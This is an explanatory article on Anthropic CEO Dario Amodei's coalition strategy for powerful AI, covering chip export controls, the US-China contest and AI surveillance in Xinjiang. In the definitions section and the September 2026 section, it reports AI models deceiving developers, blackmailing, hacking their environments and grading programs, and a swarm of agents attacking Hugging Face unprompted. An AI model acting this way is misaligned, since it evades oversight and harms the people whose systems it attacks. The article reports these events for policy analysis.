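# The "stick and carrot" strategy: a coalition of democracies for governing powerful AI against authoritarian rivals

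## Powerful AI, advanced chips and the rivalry between the United States and China

The "stick and carrot" strategy is a proposal for how democracies should handle powerful artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies take the lead in AI, use it for military superiority (the stick), and share its benefits with countries that support them (the carrot). The proposal answers an earlier question about who should have powerful AI first, and on what terms others should share it, if it may soon determine which states hold military and economic power. In practice, this mostly concerns the United States and China, whose companies compete to build the most capable models.

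### The basic terms

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines *powerful AI* as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do from a computer. It could work on a task for days or weeks, ordering materials, directing laboratory experiments and asking questions when necessary, as a good employee would. Its owner could use the hardware that trained it to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or in teams. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should do if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027.

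Other writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually refers to a less capable system. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, mostly use it for a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. *Superintelligence* means AI far smarter than any human.

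A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Claude Mythos Preview was one in April 2026, when Anthropic released it to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, access to the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Such a model would also help attackers find bugs before developers do, which is one reason governments care who gets it early.

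*Compute* means the chips, software and data centres that developers need to train and run AI. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip, cost $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI trends. For more than a decade, models have improved predictably as developers gave them more compute. Talent and data matter too, but researchers can change employers and data can be copied in seconds. Chips are easier for governments to control because they are physical goods that can be stopped at a port.

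Software is harder to restrict, especially when its makers give it away. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in May 2024, reportedly after training it on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before American restrictions began. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

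*Loss of control* is a danger that comes from the AI itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The systems would be pursuing aims that their makers did not intend. In one of Amodei's hypothetical examples, a model concludes that it is in a video game and that it wins by defeating all the other players, including humanity. Developers have already seen milder problems, with models that deceive, blackmail, or cheat by hacking their software environment.

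A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, illustrates the idea with the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same mismatch.

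Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and a state that has them can still destroy the cities of an enemy with better tanks. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would find the submarines and sabotage the missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, disagrees, because a nuclear power can use decoys, keep its systems off networks and vary its routines, and no attacker can rehearse such a strike under real conditions. Much of the case for and against the stick depends on whether superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal.

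### Who makes AI chips

The first step in making AI chips is designing them, which Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD do in the United States and Huawei does in China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide by late 2025. The designers depend on specialised software, and two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and Germany's Siemens hold 70% of the market for it, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*.

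The most complex machine a factory needs to turn these plans into chips is the extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machine, which uses light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. It can weigh 165 tons, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes it. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) lists the other top equipment suppliers as Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States.

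Most chip designers don't manufacture their own chips. They send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan, which China claims as its own.

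The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised kind that is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. They ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in the finished package. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the worst they had seen in 25 years in the industry.

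A buyer cut off from any one of these steps cannot finish a competitive chip, so the United States and a few allies can deny chips to everyone else. China's alternative was still small in 2025, when Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips. But the allies have to act together, because one defector could undo most of the effect. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China, working alone, would probably have needed decades to replace the equipment that American firms stopped selling, but might have needed a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

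### How export controls work

An export control is at bottom a licence requirement. A company must ask its government before it sells certain goods to certain buyers, and the government may refuse. American rules, as CSIS explains, can attach to several things:

- the item, such as a chip above a set level of performance;
- the buyer, through the Entity List, a register of firms and institutions that includes Huawei;
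- the use, such as the production of advanced chips;
- the help that Americans give, so that an American engineer may need a licence to assist a Chinese chip factory even if no American product is involved.

The rule with the longest reach is the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. American machines are so common in chip factories that, in CSIS's reading, the December 2024 version of the rule covers effectively all chips in the world.

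American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). From 2018 the first Trump administration began to restrict sales, mostly by putting individual companies such as Huawei on the Entity List. On 7 October 2022, under President Biden, the Commerce Department restricted what China as a whole could buy, covering high-end AI chips, supercomputers and the means of making advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called it the most expansive export control action in decades. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the aim in December 2023: "No way are we going to let them catch up."

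Nvidia found the first gap in the export limits by selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that the limits allowed. The Commerce Department said these chips were nearly as good for training AI. It closed the gap in October 2023, but DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which the original rules had allowed. R1's release in January 2025 surprised investors so much that the Nasdaq stock index fell 3.1% in a day.

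Getting allies to adopt similar controls was harder. Most of them base their controls on agreements against the spread of weapons, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which adds an item to its list only if every member, including Russia, agrees. An addition can take up to three years, and the founding document forbids controls directed at any one state. The United States therefore negotiated separately with the Netherlands and Japan, the two governments that mattered most for chipmaking machines. Both introduced their own licence requirements in 2023, with Japan's covering 23 types of equipment. A small group of democracies was therefore already denying a technology to China more than a year before Amodei proposed a larger coalition.

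### How the idea of a race entered American policy

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, traces those fears from that point. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, helped develop the 2022 export controls.

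ChatGPT appeared a month after those controls. Officials in Washington had been worried about military and industrial competition in general, but some now came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently.

The best-known statement of this view is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published on 4 June 2024. Lawfare summarised it as expecting AGI as soon as 2027. The chapter on the free world argues that China could still compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. In a tight race, both sides would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. A two-year lead would let democracies pause for, say, six months to make their systems safe, but a two-month lead would leave no time for caution. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty fanciful,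 at least at first, because a country could win everything by cheating for a few months. He instead favoured "an alliance of democracies" with a healthy lead, which would enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. His model was nuclear policy, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on weapons, with American military power in the background. This proposal contained both the stick and the carrot four months before Amodei's essay.

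Critics see a financial motive in the same history. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that the company could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner later launched a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

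Whether the race is real does not depend on the motives of those who invoke it, and the companies and funders involved did not all favor the same policy. Anthropic invokes China to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two of the institutions that the article credits with shaping the Biden policy.

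The more serious criticism is that the Chinese government does not seem to have been running the race that Aschenbrenner described. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring paths towards general AI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led dash for AGI would require. This does not rule out a contest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and China set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before the American controls. Even Anthropic now warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

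At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, estimated in May that the American lead was several months or more, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain.

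## The stick-and-carrot proposal and how it changed from 2024 to 2026

The stick-and-carrot strategy first appeared in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where it takes up only three paragraphs. Most of the essay is about what powerful AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. Amodei then pointed out that people could have these benefits and still go to war, and turned to how AI might affect peace and democracy.

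### The October 2024 version

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy. Dictators, unlike diseases, can use AI to fight back, and it will probably be especially good at the propaganda and surveillance they rely on. Amodei also recalls how badly earlier forecasts went. Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, wrote about a final triumph of liberal democracy after the Cold War. American policymakers thought trade would liberalise China. The internet, which many expected to weaken dictators, may have helped them. Amodei concludes that victory for democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that people who want it will have to fight for it.

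He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. Preventing such abuses requires much more than self-defence does. For example, NATO kept the Soviet army out of West Germany for forty years but could not stop the secret police from abusing people in East Germany.

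Amodei calls the plan his "current guess". It has seven steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, including the chips and the machines that make them.
2. It scales quickly, building more powerful models with more compute.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses its lead in AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
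5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to a wider and wider group of countries, which in return support its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
6. As more of the world joins, the worst adversaries become isolated.
7. The coalition offers those adversaries the same bargain as everyone else. They stop competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid a fight with a stronger enemy.

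Amodei says the lead could be "even just a temporary one". If it lasted a year, the coalition would have only that year to build the weapons, sign up partners and isolate its adversaries before they had equally good AI. In 2024 he hoped that democracies could turn their superiority into a durable advantage, but he did not explain how.

The carrot could be very large. Earlier in the essay, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half of the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per head in five to ten years. Amodei also thinks that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in about the same time.

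Few governments would lightly refuse the benefits the coalition offers. But Amodei describes these benefits as a down payment on the dignity and equality "we owe to every human being on earth" before he makes them part of a bargain. He does not say which benefits the coalition would withhold from a country that refused its support. Withholding a malaria vaccine would put great pressure on a poor country, but would be very hard to defend. The coalition could more easily justify withholding chips or frontier models, but these matter less to a country with few data centres.

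Amodei compares the bargain to Atoms for Peace, the programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. North (2025), in a commentary on extracts from the essay, suggests that the programme was "a damp squib", since the nuclear stand-off continued. Amodei asked countries to support a strategy for promoting democracy, which is much harder for a king or a general than limiting weapons under the nuclear bargain that Aschenbrenner took as his model, because a ruler can limit weapons without changing how he governs.

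If everything worked, the result could be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and for some time afterwards the United States and its allies had no serious military rival. Amodei would like that position to last, and he presents this as the optimistic outcome. He says it would require governments and AI companies to work closely together, and the coalition to make "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how much to threaten and how much to offer.

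He also thinks that AI might come to favour democracy after all, once democracies control the best systems. They could offer people in autocracies information and AI services that the governments there cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to rally people against a dictator. North sees no obvious way to do this, because authoritarian governments are good at controlling airwaves and handsets. Amodei himself writes that free information has a good chance of undermining authoritarianism "as long as the authoritarians can't censor it".

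This hope is hard to reconcile with the last step of the plan. A ruling party that accepted the bargain would get medicines and economic growth, but its citizens might also get an AI adviser on how to overthrow it. Amodei does not say whether the coalition would withdraw the adviser from countries whose governments had accepted the bargain. If it would not, the bargain has little to offer the rulers who would have to accept it.

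### The missing RAND paper and a similar proposal

Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". The word "entente" is best known from the alliance of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. He explained in a footnote that this was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper describing roughly the same strategy. RAND does not seem to have published a paper with that title, and the footnote still read "forthcoming" in September 2026, almost two years after the essay came out.

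Even so, critics have attributed the strategy partly to RAND. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, credits the name to both Amodei and RAND, and says other people privately call the idea "hegemony" or "crush China".

RAND researchers have published more than one view. *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* urges Washington to work closely with Tokyo on advanced AI so that China does not dominate it. This applies part of the entente idea to a single ally. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller say outright that this is not a strategy for winning the AI race or slowing it down.

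The proposal closest to Amodei's appeared two months later. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argued that the United States must "start working very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. They called this "coalition defense". The name emphasizes protection more than Amodei's "robust military superiority" does, although both plans depend on staying ahead.

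The four authors were Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, who had led the National Security Commission on AI; and Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND. Their agreement with Amodei shows that the idea had support well beyond Anthropic, but the two groups had some contact. Amodei later thanked Cuéllar for comments on two of the essays in which he revised the strategy, and Matheny for comments on one.

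### January 2026: limits on what democracies may do

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published fifteen months after the original essay, Amodei explained how a temporary lead might become permanent. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the country in front could keep pulling away. He concluded that an authoritarian country must not reach this loop first. He did not expect defensive technology alone to solve the problem, because only a country with comparably powerful AI could build good enough defences. Democracies would have to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. A coalition that led in powerful AI could then contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

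Amodei's largest addition to the strategy concerns the danger of a democracy with a permanent lead. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed in order by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. Democratic governments normally have safeguards that stop them from turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a handful of people might get round those safeguards. Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

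The rule he proposes is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He applies it to four tools:

- mass surveillance of a country's own people, which he rules out;
- mass propaganda aimed at them, which he also rules out;
- fully autonomous weapons, which he would allow with great caution, because democracies may need them to defend places such as Ukraine and Taiwan;
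- AI that plans strategy for a government, which he would allow with similar care.

Amodei thinks existing law does not fully address government misuse of AI, even in the United States. It would probably be constitutional for the government to record every public conversation. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity.

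The rule is hard to follow because an army of autonomous drones, the most obvious form of the stick, is also the first item on Amodei's own list of tools that tend to favour autocracies. His main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might share control. Sharing control would keep a coalition's own leaders in check, but it would also slow the coalition somewhat in war.

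Amodei had also begun to change his view of how fast AI should be developed. He still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and no one could enforce an agreement. But he thought that if democracies denied those countries chips and chipmaking machines for a few years, they could use the extra time to build AI more carefully. He now wanted the lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner had, as well as for the military and political reasons in the 2024 passage. He remained sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he thought biological weapons might be an exception, since dictators do not want bioterrorist attacks either.

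### May 2026: Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its policy paper *2028*, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities if they acted quickly. The company looked at four fronts and considered model intelligence the most important. The others were how well a country uses AI at home, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and whether a country can stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. A country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead if it put them to use faster.

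In the good scenario, governments have tightened chip controls and made smuggling difficult. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the lead is growing. When American companies release much more capable models, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Democracies use their models to fix weaknesses in their computer systems, which makes them harder for Chinese hackers to break into. The lead attracts partners, who bring a larger market and more influence over the rules, and scientists keep moving to where the best work is happening. China has more reason to cooperate on AI governance and trade because the United States has more to bargain with.

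In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China still makes too few advanced chips, but its companies smuggle American ones, rent them in foreign data centres or buy them under loosened rules. They also rely on *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. China adopts AI across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, which outweighs the small gap in quality. Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI services across much of the developing world, using older chips that China can spare because it has American ones at home.

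To bring about the good scenario, Anthropic recommends that governments close the gaps in chip and equipment controls, including the one that lets Chinese companies remotely use American chips located in other countries. It also recommends that they punish distillation, help American companies detect it, and promote exports of American AI so that Chinese suppliers do not become established.

The gap between Chinese and American models in the bad scenario is about the same as the one Anthropic estimated for May 2026. So the company thinks democracies will lose ground even if the gap doesn't change, because a lead of a few months will matter more once AI is more powerful. This may be right, but the two scenarios cannot show it. They differ mainly in whether Washington follows Anthropic's advice, and they leave out obvious possibilities, such as China catching up despite strict controls or an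 American government abusing a large lead. Anthropic also doesn't describe how Beijing would respond to a widening gap, beyond saying that the American advantage would deter aggression.

The carrot is also different in the good scenario. In 2024 Amodei proposed distributing the benefits of AI in return for political support, whereas in this scenario other countries mostly buy American products. Every company at the frontier is American, presumably including Anthropic. The French or South Korean government might welcome protection from China but still hesitate to join a coalition as a customer.

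The paper is slightly more conciliatory toward China than Amodei's January essay. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate.

### June 2026: six principles for the coalition

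A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described how the coalition would work, starting with a more dramatic picture of the stick. In a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. A nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. That gap is longer than the one- or two-year lead that Anthropic had just set as its aim.

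Amodei's six principles included managing the supply chain together. Coalition members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. He wanted the United States to tighten its own controls, called two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step, and asked allied democracies to consider similar laws. Sharing chips and equipment made membership more valuable than in the 2024 version, because members would get the means to build and run AI as well as its benefits.

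Coalition members would also coordinate on AI's risks. At home, Amodei wanted independent experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. If members adopted compatible rules, companies would not have to satisfy a different regime in each country, and police and intelligence agencies could work together against terrorists who try to build weapons with AI.

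The third principle is benefit sharing, or giving other countries access to AI or to the medicines and growth it produces. Amodei's main example is drug approval. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to produce many more drug candidates. If members harmonised their rules, they could test and approve these drugs faster. This proposal is far more practical but much smaller than the 2024 promise to distribute the benefits of powerful AI.

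Under mutual defence, members would use AI to protect each other and guard against their adversaries' AI. Together they would ensure they had enough drones, cyberdefences, automated factories and secure computing power for classified work, and they would share the intelligence that AI helps them collect. The last item, macroeconomic cooperation, reflects Amodei's fear that AI will cause lasting unemployment. A jobs crisis in one country can spread to its trading partners, so members would coordinate measures such as wage insurance, which covers part of the lost income when a worker has to take a lower-paid job.

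The remaining principle, the rejection of AI-powered repression, turns the limits of January into a condition of membership. Members must have safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States:

- autonomous weapons must answer to courts, legislatures and senior commanders, perhaps through an off switch that a court or legal panel controls;
- governments may not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people;
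- police and intelligence agencies may not get round privacy law by buying personal data in bulk from private companies;
- anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government has a right to AI advice as good as the government's own.

The United States did not meet these conditions when Amodei wrote. He says that American law still allowed agencies to buy personal data and analyse it in bulk. The United States, as the coalition's most important member, would therefore have to change its own laws before it could fairly demand that other members meet the conditions.

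Amodei would start with democracies, then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards, and ideally include the whole world. This loosens the 2024 terms, which required countries to support a strategy for promoting democracy. A monarchy could now qualify without holding elections, as long as it did not use AI to repress its people. In exchange, it would get chips, protection and medicines while keeping "full authority over its own affairs". That phrase is hard to reconcile with rules on how a state polices its own citizens. A government that cared more about getting chips than following the rules would also have a strong incentive to promise compliance and hide its surveillance.

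Wider membership also brings back a risk from the January essay, in which Amodei warned that non-democratic countries with large data centres could seize them and use the AI inside for their own ends. Under the June principles, some of those countries could receive chips freely as members. Amodei considered seizure a smaller risk than China's own AI development. A coalition might reduce the risk of seizure by limiting how much compute any one member hosts, but he did not propose such a limit.

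In The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a technology journalist calls the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because it joins like-minded democracies in a group protected by export controls. The comparison holds even though other governments can join, since NATO's founding members in 1949 included Portugal, which was then a dictatorship.

### September 2026: slowing down

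Amodei (2026) gave up speed as a goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Eight months earlier, he had called substantial slowing untenable.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. In January he had seen this feedback loop as a reason for democracies to build powerful AI first, but in September he feared that it could advance AI faster than anyone could learn to understand and control it, no matter who was ahead.

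In the other development, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed *pacing*, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law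 was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei warned that compliance would be hard to verify, and said that the steps did not have to happen strictly in order.

The table compares the October 2024 proposal with its later versions.

| | October 2024 | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Scale quickly | By September 2026, slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up | Democracies should stay ahead |
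| Membership | Democracies, with a growing circle of supporters | From June 2026, less aligned states may join if they meet the standards | Democracies start the coalition and try to draw in the rest of the world |
| Conditions | Support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy | From June 2026, reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards, which bind democracies too | Countries must accept the coalition's terms to get its full benefits |
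| Attitude to China and other rivals | Isolate the worst adversaries, then offer them the bargain | Safety talks from a position of strength (May 2026), then an attempt at global coordination (September 2026) | Distrust of authoritarian governments with powerful AI |

Amodei believes that the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability, but that may be longer than the American lead, based on Anthropic's estimate in May. If the democracies alone slowed down by that much, Chinese companies could catch up before the extra time ran out. To prevent that, the democracies would have to slow China by a similar amount through tighter chip controls, or persuade Beijing to slow down with them.

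## What authoritarian governments do with AI, and whether a democratic lead would stop it

Amodei has revised much of his strategy since 2024, but not his main reason for it. He fears that an authoritarian government with powerful AI could control its people so completely that they could never get rid of it. Governments already use weaker AI to control people, so there is some evidence on whether he is right. But his fear supports the strategy only if a democratic lead in AI would help people living under authoritarian governments.

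### Why dictators need other people

A dictator can't repress a country alone. People have to listen to phone calls, decide who is dangerous, make arrests and fire on crowds. These people can refuse, warn the victim or change sides. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, and three days later a firing squad shot him.

Amodei argues that needing people to carry out orders limits what today's autocracies can do, because most people will only go so far in being cruel to others. An AI system has no such limit unless its makers build one in. If AI could watch people, judge them and use force against them, a government could use it to carry out orders that its own police would have refused. Its citizens would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with, and the regime might last indefinitely.

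There is a strong argument that AI would remove the protection people get from human enforcers who can refuse orders, but that protection has often been poor. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and under a new commander his troops joined the crackdown and fired on the crowds.

The claim that such a regime could last forever is also weaker than the rest. A government that replaced its police with machines would still need engineers and commanders to run them, and each of these people would have far more power than a policeman. Since 1945, dictators have lost power to insiders much more often than to popular uprisings. AI could help a dictator spy on insiders, but he would have to trust whoever ran the system. He would also have to trust the AI itself, and current models sometimes deceive their developers.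 If he replaced his soldiers with AI, his life would depend on its obedience.

### How the four tools would replace them

Amodei worries about four AI tools, each of which would take over a different part of the work of repression. *Surveillance* would replace informers and analysts. Amodei thinks powerful AI could break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could also detect disloyalty spreading through a town and help the police suppress it early.

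*Autonomous weapons* would replace soldiers. A swarm of armed drones that could defeat a foreign army could also follow every citizen of its own country. *Propaganda* would reduce the need for both surveillance and force. Amodei mentions people who have become delusional after long conversations with chatbots, or who treat one as a girlfriend. He imagines a much more capable AI companion that gets to know someone over years and gradually changes all their opinions. *Strategic planning* would replace the ruler's advisers. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who outmanoeuvred most of Europe, and expects it to work out how best to combine surveillance, weapons and propaganda.

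Of the uses of AI that Amodei describes, only surveillance is already widespread. The drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous when he wrote in January 2026, and he gives no example of a government planning repression with AI. His evidence on propaganda comes from commercial products whose makers weren't trying to change anyone's beliefs. It suggests that some people are very susceptible to chatbots, but it doesn't show that a government could use them to brainwash most of a population.

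### Policing in Xinjiang

The best-documented surveillance system is in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities there detained up to a million people, by credible estimates, in "political education" camps. Police and other officials used a phone app connected to a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

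Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* explains how the system worked. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. Because the researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, they could see the app's instructions to officials but not the data it held on anyone.

Officials used the app to record details such as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre, and linked them to an identity card number. The system also tracked people's phones, vehicles, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. It flagged anyone who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to somebody else or left their home area without permission. Other grounds for suspicion included avoiding the front door, not socialising with neighbours, and using any of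 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp. Officials then investigated the people on the resulting lists and sent some of them to the camps.

Much of this hardly needed AI. A database and a simple threshold are enough to flag high electricity use. People did most of the work: they visited the homes, typed in the answers and decided whom to detain. The government had to bring in staff from elsewhere. In a leaked speech from June 2018, China's minister of public security reportedly said that 1,500 officers from across the country had gone to help in Xinjiang's prisons the year before, and that another 1,000 had followed. Anthropic may well be right to cite Xinjiang as repression on a scale that humans could not have achieved alone, but that repression also took a great many people.

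The app did make it harder for those humans to refuse. It scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and let supervisors monitor them, so an officer who skipped a family would leave a gap in the records. A government can make its enforcers more obedient long before it can do without them, using software far less capable than powerful AI. Amodei's argument is mainly about replacing enforcers, but monitoring them may matter sooner.

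The Chinese government says it has closed the camps, which it calls vocational training centres. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many problematic laws and policies remained in place, according to WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024), a report in a trade-law journal.

### Protest and facial recognition in the rest of China

Xinjiang shows what a determined government can do, but not how much of it depended on the technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this across China in *AI-tocracy*. They compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI for police and other security agencies with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

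When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, local government purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Areas with many protests might differ from others in ways that also affect purchases, so the researchers repeated the test using only the unrest they could attribute to the weather. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

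It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore measured how much unrest was affected by weather that favoured protest. The effect was about a quarter smaller in areas where the police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. It fell by about half where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras.

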